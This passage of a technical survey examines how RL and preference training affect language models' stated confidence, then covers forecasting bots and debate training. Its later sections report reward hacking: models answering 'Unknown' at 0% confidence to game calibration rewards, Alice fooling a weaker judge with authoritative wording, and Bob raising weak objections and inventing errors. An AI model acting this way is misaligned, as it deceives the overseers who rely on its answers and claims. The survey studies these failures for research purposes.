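| The same, with a corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results for this model are mixed. ECE fell on four of the six tests when the model answered directly, and on five when it reasoned first. For Mistral-7B, another open model, ECE on direct answers rose on five of the six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time.

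A model's confidence can rise while its ECE falls. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, that sum rose slightly after ordinary PPO on all six tests, so the model probably did become more confident. On four of the tests, accuracy rose by more than the sum did, so ECE fell. A lower ECE after training therefore doesn't show that a model has become more cautious.

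The third row is better evidence of harm. In ordinary PPO, no prompt included a request for a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings could have little effect on the model. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did include one, and an uncorrected reward model scored the whole response, accuracy and ECE added up to about 0.99 or 1.00 on every test, as they would if the model gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer, much as Dora gave 90% to all ten claims. Its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance.

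PPO-M differs from this version only in its reward model, so comparing them is a fair test of the cause. Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on pairs in which the answer stayed the same and only the confidence rating changed. It learned to score the high rating above the low one if people had preferred the answer, and below it if they had rejected the answer. This requires no answer key, but the comparisons still don't show whether the preferred answer is correct. If people preferred 406 to 480, the reward model learns to reward high confidence in 406, even if 406 is wrong. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, which should make such cases less common but can't rule them out.

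PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores the rest, and then calculates

reward = R + 2 × (R − running average of R) × (s − 0.5)

where R is the score of the answer without its rating and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 above the running average. Stating 90% adds 0.4 to its reward, and stating 10% subtracts 0.4. For an answer that scores 0.5 below the average, it is the other way round.

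This formula isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in s, so the model does best by reporting 100% for any answer it expects to score above average and 0% for any other. The running average also mixes rewards from different prompts, which comparisons don't put on a common scale. PPO-C still reduced ECE, probably because the model started out far too confident and any pressure to lower its ratings on weak answers helped. If a model were already well calibrated, the same formula could make its calibration worse.

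The two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, brought the ratings closer to the model's accuracy on average but did little to improve discrimination, so the ratings were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A version for DPO did better. Leng and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO and trained it further on the usual pairs plus pairs that differed only in confidence. Averaged over the same six tests with direct answers, ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.26 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data reduced ECE to 0.32 but left AUROC at 0.54. The extra data therefore explain about half of the improvement in ECE, but not the rise in AUROC. Preference training can evidently make a model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy if confidence is one of the things being compared.

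### Three training methods on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. They started three runs from the same version of Qwen3-4B and used the same data from seven tests. Four were classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, and the other three asked for free-form answers to mathematics and trivia questions.

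On the classification tasks, Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On the free-form tasks, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Both measures rely on token probabilities, unlike the ratings that Leng and colleagues studied.

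| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on all three measures. This fits the theory, because its loss is the log score and the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Learning to predict "Yes" or "No" under that loss directly trains the model to state probabilities. Neither DPO nor GRPO uses such a loss. DPO fits probabilities to data, but they are the probabilities that one answer is better than another.

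Xie and colleagues summarize the results as showing that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods reduced ECE compared with the starting model. They attribute this reduction to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. That could account for most of the change under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8. It explains less of the change under DPO, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6.

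DPO's lower AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tests, gains and losses nearly cancel out. The model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so the AUROC there is based on relatively few errors. The drop may be real, but it is weak evidence that DPO reduces discrimination in general.

The experiment shows most clearly that GRPO and DPO did little to repair confidence that was already too extreme. The starting model's confidence was close to zero on some questions and close to one on most others. Xie and colleagues demonstrated the practical drawback with a system that looked up information whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to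 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the operator could choose almost any balance between the number of lookups and accuracy.

Qwen3-4B had already been through GRPO in the last step of its original training, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO or DPO would do to a well-calibrated model. Xie and colleagues also tested each version on the same kinds of task it was trained on, so supervised fine-tuning may have taught the model how often it is right on these seven tests without making it better at judging unfamiliar questions. They warn that their confidence estimates may be unreliable on questions unlike the training data.

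Supervised fine-tuning can also harm a model if the model didn't write the examples itself. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on correct solutions that the model had written raised accuracy to 94.6%.

### How well released models forecast

Nearly all released models go through some preference training or other reinforcement learning, yet their calibration varies widely, which suggests that such training doesn't always ruin it. Xie and colleagues tested five open models as released and found average ECEs from 0.111 for GLM-4-9B to 0.256 for Gemma-3-4B. GLM-4-9B was well calibrated on three of the four classification tasks, with ECEs below 0.04, but had an ECE of 0.315 on trivia questions without supporting text.

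Forecasting tournaments provide a harder test with newer models, because nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts. Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026 with 173 bots. On 99 of the questions, it compared the median forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professional forecasters (for numerical questions, it averaged the forecasts instead). The comparison used a head-to-head version of the Peer score:

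score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

The bots averaged −1.25 points per question against the professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had averaged −20. The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 41% probability when the professionals gave it 50%, and −1.25 if they gave it 49.4%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the following tournament. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records, the best models had also likely reached parity with those people.

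Metaculus doesn't report the bots' calibration in these results, but the scores somewhat limit how bad it could be. On the same scale, Carl would lose to Bea by about 43 points per question, because he has the same information but exaggerates it. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' average score in spring 2026 ran from −4.9 to 2.4. The bot team could have exaggerated nearly as much as Carl only if it also had far better information than the professionals. The bots could still have made smaller calibration errors and offset them with better discrimination.

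These scores are for forecasting systems, which add a good deal to the language models inside them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual addition as a scaffold, a program that guides a model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to delegate work to other copies of itself. The winner of the spring tournament ran several kinds of search in parallel, read the web pages that would settle each question, and combined results from multiple runs.

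Metaculus also entered 65 simple bots. They shared a prompt of about 30 lines and differed mostly in their language model. Each searched for news, made five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. The prompt included instructions to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about, and a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The best of these bots used GPT-5.1 and came 18th. A year earlier, the best simple bot had come second of 96, so elaborate systems have pulled ahead. In a survey after its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus likewise concluded that scaffold design matters much more once everyone uses a leading model.

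The language model still makes a large difference. Metaculus ran eight models at a standard setting and again with more reasoning, and all eight scored better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's score against the other simple bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

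No tournament compared the same system using a model from before and after preference training, so the results can't show how much harm that training did or how much of it the scaffold repaired. They do show that a system using an extensively post-trained model can give probabilities about as accurate as those of leading human forecasters. One way a system can compensate for an overconfident model is to combine forecasts. If four runs give an event between 60% and 75% and a fifth gives it 99%, the median is the same as if the fifth had given it 80%. The spring results fit this explanation, although the differences could be due to chance. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker forecasters, and in the summer tournament a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

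## Comparison experiments with rewards tied to correct answers

Preference training compares answers with one another and relies on opinions about them. A control condition with neither feature helps show how much of a model's overconfidence they cause. The usual control gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 for any other. Developers often train models this way on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

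Most experiments with this reward use GRPO, which still compares a model's answers to the same question. But subtracting a group's mean did no measurable harm in the experiments with forecasts. If a model becomes overconfident under a right-or-wrong reward when the method only subtracts the mean, the comparison is probably not the cause.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average. Guessing earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" whenever that chance is above zero, so training makes admissions of doubt less likely. If the model also states its confidence but the reward ignores it, the guess earns the same average of 0.2 whether the model says it is 20% or 99% sure.

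A penalty for wrong answers changes this. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz proposed by Kalai and three coauthors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t ÷ (1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the quiz. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". If it is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

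A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Suppose instead that the model states a confidence c, the quiz then draws t at random, and the answer counts only if c is above t. Overstating c would make the answer count at thresholds where the model expects to lose points, and understating it would exclude the answer at thresholds where the model expects to gain them. If the quiz draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), the average reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this type that favors both honest confidence and the most likely answer is a weighted sum of this kind over thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

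### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with exactly this reward, which they wrote as

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. A 20% guess still earns 0.04, so guessing still pays, but the model now has a reason to label the guess as one.

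They started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained one model with the right-or-wrong reward and another with the reward that includes the Brier term. They repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems. The models trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated their confidence only in the tests after training. In the table, "Other tasks" refers to six tests for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

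| Training task | Reward | Accuracy, same task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
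| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. It did on the unfamiliar tasks, but on the tasks used in training, ECE fell because accuracy rose. The model's confidence rose as well. Accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.93 and 0.95 for the base model and to about 1 after right-or-wrong training, which again suggests nearly 100% confidence in every answer. But the base model was already very overconfident and barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so its calibration had little room to get worse. The Brier term improved calibration much more than the ordinary reward harmed it.

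The token probabilities of the HotpotQA model with the right-or-wrong reward still contained information that its stated confidence didn't. The average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. These averages were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. The model therefore resembled Dora in its stated confidence and Carl in its token probabilities. On mathematics, however, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52.

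The models trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence, which might have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model's ECE was still 0.09 without the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where the Brier-trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

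### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

The Brier score alone would be a poor reward for a model that chooses its own answers, because the model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Adding 1 for a right answer prevents this, but only if the calibration term isn't too large. Doubling the Brier term gives a model that accurately reports its probability p of being right an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%. With a log score in place of the Brier term, the expected reward is negative when p is below about 65%. Below these thresholds, nonsense with 0% confidence earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt.

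Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions, and two other small models on some of them. On a version of HotpotQA that lacks two of the sources, training with the right-or-wrong reward led to 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. The doubled Brier term reduced these figures to 53% and 10%, and the log term reduced them to 20% and 2%. Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. On a set of difficult math problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That response is appropriate when the model can't answer the question, but under these rewards it also has a higher expected score than an attempt with a 40% chance of being right.

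The incentive didn't always have this effect. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term cost almost no accuracy:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 67.4% | 99.1% | 0.317 | 0.53 |
| With Brier term | 66.8% | 69.2% | 0.024 | 0.82 |
| With doubled Brier term | 67.1% | 66.9% | 0.039 | 0.84 |
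| With log term | 63.4% | 55.1% | 0.083 | 0.86 |
| Brier score alone | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.005 | – |

The first two rows are the cleanest controlled comparison available, because only the reward differed. Both models stated a confidence throughout training, and neither run used GRPO's division. The prompt included a warning that high confidence would lower the score for wrong answers. This wasn't true under the right-or-wrong reward, and that model's average confidence rose from 95% before reinforcement learning to 99%.

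An ECE of 0.024 is excellent, but it depends on the mix of questions, because underconfidence on easy problems largely cancels overconfidence on hard ones. The model trained with the Brier term was right on 95% of easy problems, with an average stated confidence of 86%. On hard problems it was right 31% of the time and its average stated confidence was 50%, so someone who used it only for those would find it overconfident by about 19 percentage points.

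### Training answers and confidence separately

A combined reward does little to reinforce correct reasoning when the model's stated confidence is far too low. A correct solution with a stated confidence of 10% earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, hardly more than the 0 for a wrong solution with a stated confidence of 0%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also proves that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration for an overconfident model if its confidence is a function of its response probabilities and tends to be higher for right answers. Changes that raise accuracy then also raise confidence, which is already too high.

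Their remedy is to reward the two parts of a response separately. The tokens of the solution receive a reward only for correctness. The tokens of the confidence receive

−|c − target|

where the target is a weighted average of the answer's own result, 1 or 0, and the share of right answers in its group of eight. A single result is a noisy guide to the model's chances, and the group's share makes it less so.

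Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and averaged the results over five mathematics tests. Accuracy was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128. When they stopped separating the two parts but kept the rest of the method, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, accuracy was 56.5% and ECE was 0.139.

The distance from the target isn't a proper score, a weakness of this method that Tan and colleagues also note. Suppose a model solves 70% of its attempts at a problem and can't tell which ones. If the answer's own result and the group's share of correct answers have equal weight, the target is usually about 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. The average distance is smallest when the model reports 85%, because that is the target 70% of the time, so its best report is 15 points too high.

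*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* includes a rerun of both methods on the same model, with three training runs each and a partly different set of mathematics tests. Separate rewards again produced higher accuracy (72.2% vs. 68.2%), but this time a worse ECE (0.217 vs. 0.159). The evidence that separate rewards protect accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve calibration.

A model's habits before training can also limit what any of these rewards achieve. If a model writes 95% after every answer, the reward cannot reinforce 60%, because the model never produces it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes starting with supervised training on confidence targets taken from the model's own repeated attempts. Damani and colleagues prepared their mathematics model more simply, with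 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This reduced ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Two meanings of overconfidence

Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning itself causes overconfidence because it concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Ma and colleagues prove that a model can maximize its expected accuracy on a question by giving all its probability to a single correct response, and they regard overconfidence as built into this kind of training. But when Bereket and Leskovec trained a model with PPO, using a log score as the reward, its forecasts were well calibrated.

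These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the reward is the log score of the forecast. The model does best by writing "70%" every time, so training pushes the token probability of "70%" toward 100%. That token probability is extreme, as Xie and colleagues would expect, but the forecast of 70% is correct. On a right-or-wrong question, training instead pushes the probability of one answer toward 100%, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example.

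Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. After GRPO training with right-or-wrong rewards, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence measured by the probability of the response, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

Neither theory predicts how a model's stated confidence will change when the reward doesn't depend on it. It rose to nearly 100% in experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. In the rerun in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, accuracy and ECE on mathematics added up to about 0.91 both before and after ordinary GRPO, so average confidence probably changed little. Stated confidence may drift under such a reward, but not necessarily upward.

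### Replacing the answer key with a calibrated judge

Many tasks have no answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge model's probability that an answer is correct as the reward instead. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. They presented the two options in both orders, averaged the results, and corrected the average p with

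r = σ(1.036 × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − 0.556)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. A raw judgment of 80% becomes 71%. They fitted the two constants on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and then left them unchanged. In separate tests on fixed data, about a hundred labels were enough.

They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, with r as the reward and without GRPO's division. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge's ECE on the answers the model produced during training was 0.074. A judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141 after the same kind of correction.

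The judge's calibration was worse on problems that the model usually failed. In a run on 1,758 of these, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28%, but only 17% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor had fitted the correction on answers of mixed difficulty, and it didn't transfer to these harder problems. The judge was also overconfident about code, probably because it could read programs but not run them. Before correction, only 74% of the programs it rated above 90% worked. The correction fitted on mathematics left an ECE of 0.142 on code, and refitting it with 100 labeled programs reduced this to 0.090. These results come from one training run per reward, and the researchers' company built the judge.

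All these calibration figures describe the judge. The trained model did not output any confidence estimates, and nobody measured its calibration. If the judge is calibrated, r has the same average as the answer key's score of 1 or 0, so on average it rewards guessing just as much.

Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't try replacing y with r in the formula of Damani and colleagues, which would also score the model's stated confidence. The model would then do best by stating the probability it expects from the judge. With a calibrated judge, this is the model's real chance of being right, but on the hard problems above it would be about 28% when the real chance was 17%.

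### How much of the damage comes from relative scoring

Three comparisons, each within a single study, separate the possible causes.

| Change in training | Study | ECE before the change | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the stated confidence with a Brier term | Tan and colleagues, BigMath | 0.317 | 0.024 |
| Subtract the group's mean instead of using PPO | Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiment | 0.038 | 0.036 |
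| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiment | 0.036 | 0.292 |

In these experiments, the comparison with other answers did essentially no damage to calibration by itself. Leaving confidence unscored and dividing by the standard deviation were each associated with an ECE of about 0.3. The tasks and models differ, so these figures don't show which problem is worse in general. Confidence can become miscalibrated under any reward that ignores it, with or without a rival. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the target that a proper scoring rule sets, so it matters most once a developer has started to score confidence.

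Even then, the division may do less harm on questions with an answer key than on forecasts. Eight forecasts of one event are all scored against the same outcome, so the spread of their scores depends strongly on that outcome. Eight attempts at a mathematics problem can include both right and wrong answers, and the difference between these then accounts for much of the spread. This may be why Ma and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.128 even though they used the division. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong would still have the original problem.

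If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, removing the relative part of the method would therefore probably do little to improve its calibration. Scoring its stated confidence would help much more.

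## Experiments that train models to win debates

Debate training scores a model against a rival using a judge's opinion, without an answer key. It can change the model's answers, the judge's verdicts, and the claims debaters make while arguing, and some of these can improve without the others. In the experiments so far, training usually improved the answers or the verdicts. It helped the debaters' claims much less, and in the largest experiment those claims became less informative.

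### Debaters with assigned sides

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early attempt to train debaters at Anthropic (2023) didn't make judges significantly more accurate. The paper reports the first success. In its experiment, two copies of a small Llama 3 model read a short story and defended different answers to a multiple-choice question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the debaters' arguments and their quotations from the story.

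The researchers wanted to use the judge's probabilities as rewards, but the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident when asked to state a probability. They trained it further on people's judgments of earlier debates, then measured its confidence by the token probability of each debater's name, which was better calibrated. A debater's reward was the judge's expected confidence in its side at the end of the debate. The researchers also tried the logarithm of this confidence, which resembles a log score but depends only on the judge's belief, not on the truth. Debaters trained on the logarithm won 41% of their debates against debaters trained on the plain confidence.

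Training raised the debaters' estimated chance of beating an average opponent from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, although the judge didn't change. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story, which probably helped because the judge couldn't read it.

The researchers also trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Each consultant was assigned the right answer half the time. The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of cases before this training and 50% afterwards. The 50% matches how often the consultant was right, but the judge had become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 36% suggests that the judge's calibration didn't fully carry over to new speakers, since the judge had learned from debates between people and between copies of GPT-4.

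Hearing both sides seems to have improved the judge's accuracy more than rebuttal did. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% of the time with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's case.

This experiment shows an effect only on verdicts. The researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, and how strongly it argued couldn't show how confident it was in that answer.

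### Debaters who choose their own answers

In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem and chose her own answer, and Bob, who criticized her solution. Each player could reason privately before writing the text the judge would see. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of her reasoning.

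The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems by itself. The model playing Alice started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results.

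They compared debate with training Alice alone, either on the same judge's verdicts or on the answer key.

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The difference of 2 percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The figures combine three runs without Bob and four with him, and there was only one run with the answer key.

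Comparing peak accuracy understates the practical advantage of debate. When Alice trained alone with the judge, her accuracy peaked early and then fell, but when she trained with Bob, it stayed near its peak. Developers need correct answers to know when accuracy has peaked, and if they had those, they could train on them directly. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half the training went into Alice's solutions and partly because the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate to keep the two players stable.

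In one version, Alice was prompted to give an incorrect final answer. Her accuracy started much lower than without that instruction, but training eventually raised it to a similar peak, with or without Bob. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a mistake, at least for this judge and these problems.

Kenton and colleagues intend to show users only Alice's first response, without Bob's criticism or the judge's votes. Users would get a somewhat more reliable answer but no estimate of how reliable it is. If Alice did state her confidence, the reward would favor whatever number best persuaded the judge.

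### How the judge's verdicts held up

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the numbers of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge who guesses at random has one of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.53. If Alice learns to make every solution more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right ones and 27 wrong ones. The MCC then falls to 0.20, but accuracy falls only from 81% to 72% because most solutions are right.

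The judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone, while her reward kept rising. This is judge hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right more often. Alice's solutions came to rely on authoritative wording and other devices that influenced the verdict without improving the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's reward rose less.

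The MCC measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well calibrated the judge is. Bea and Carl would have the same MCC, because they lean the same way on every claim. But the other results imply that the judge's votes became miscalibrated when Alice trained alone. For six votes out of eight to mean a 75% chance of being right, Alice's average share of the votes has to equal her accuracy. After the peak, her reward, which consists mostly of this share, rose while her accuracy fell, so the two could have matched at one moment at most. No such conclusion follows for the debate runs, because the judge could have had the same MCC whether it was well or badly calibrated.

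Hacking also spread easily to new problems. When Alice trained on the answer key, her reward was much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems. The gap was smaller when she trained with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A method of persuasion learned on a few problems could work on many others.

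More debate helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its MCC fell fastest when Alice trained alone, more slowly with Bob, and most slowly when Alice could also reply to Bob. With this reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as in an ordinary debate with the standard judge. Adding a reply showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the standard judge.

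In another preliminary run, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and gave the whole reward to the one it preferred. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when it assessed each solution separately, even though both versions used the same total number of judgments and a correct solution could have exposed the error in the other. Kenton and colleagues explain that the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness.

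The judge often had to choose by something like style, because both solutions were right or both were wrong. If each solution has an independent 70% chance of being right, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, which together make up 58% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because two attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together. A judge who assesses solutions one at a time can accept or reject both, but a judge who must pick a winner has to reward just one.

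### A critic who stops conceding

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice's solution was correct, but he rarely did by late training. One version of his prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and told him to confirm correct solutions. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both prompts.

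The reward explains this. Suppose Bob is 95% sure that Alice is right. If he concedes, she will probably get all eight votes and he will get nothing. If he raises a doubtful objection that changes one vote, he will get a reward of 0.125. Objecting earns more reward than conceding whatever he believes, unless the objection has no chance of changing a vote. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes, but sometimes won a few. Sharing the reward in proportion to the votes discourages desperate gambles, as the theory of debate suggests, but it also rewards weak objections.

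Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of Alice's solutions are wrong. At first Bob objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so a solution he objects to has a 77% chance of being wrong. If he later objects to everything, that chance falls to 30%, Alice's overall error rate. The fact that he objects then no longer helps the judge separate wrong solutions from right ones, just as Dora's forecasts didn't help when they were 90% for every claim. The judge can still learn something from the content of his criticism.

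Kenton and colleagues tested whether the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for it. They trained only Bob, on solutions from a fixed Alice, with a reward for classifying each solution correctly according to the answer key. Bob learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model can learn the distinction. But Bob may have learned it from the answer key, so the result doesn't show that the Bob who competed in debates could already tell when Alice was right. It also doesn't show that Bob's confidence was calibrated, since the reward depended only on the classification.

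When Bob's reward instead depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. This reward gave him no incentive to mislead, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to stick with its initial verdict.

In ordinary debate training, Bob also learned to hack the judge. Without a limit on the length of his criticism, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A judge who nearly always sides with Bob gives Alice almost the same reward for a right solution as for a wrong one, which leaves her little to learn from. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this collapse, but a short criticism can't always explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, Bob used emphatic language and exaggerated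 the mistakes he found. Kenton and colleagues think training debaters will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

They compare Bob to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts, and accept that he may lie if this leads to better answers from Alice. This was roughly the outcome in a run with a weakened judge, where Bob's prompt told him to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. He kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts suffered, but Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without this instruction. That result is acceptable to a developer who wants good answers, but not to someone who wants to use Bob's claims to judge how far to trust an answer.

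### Why answers can improve while verdicts get worse

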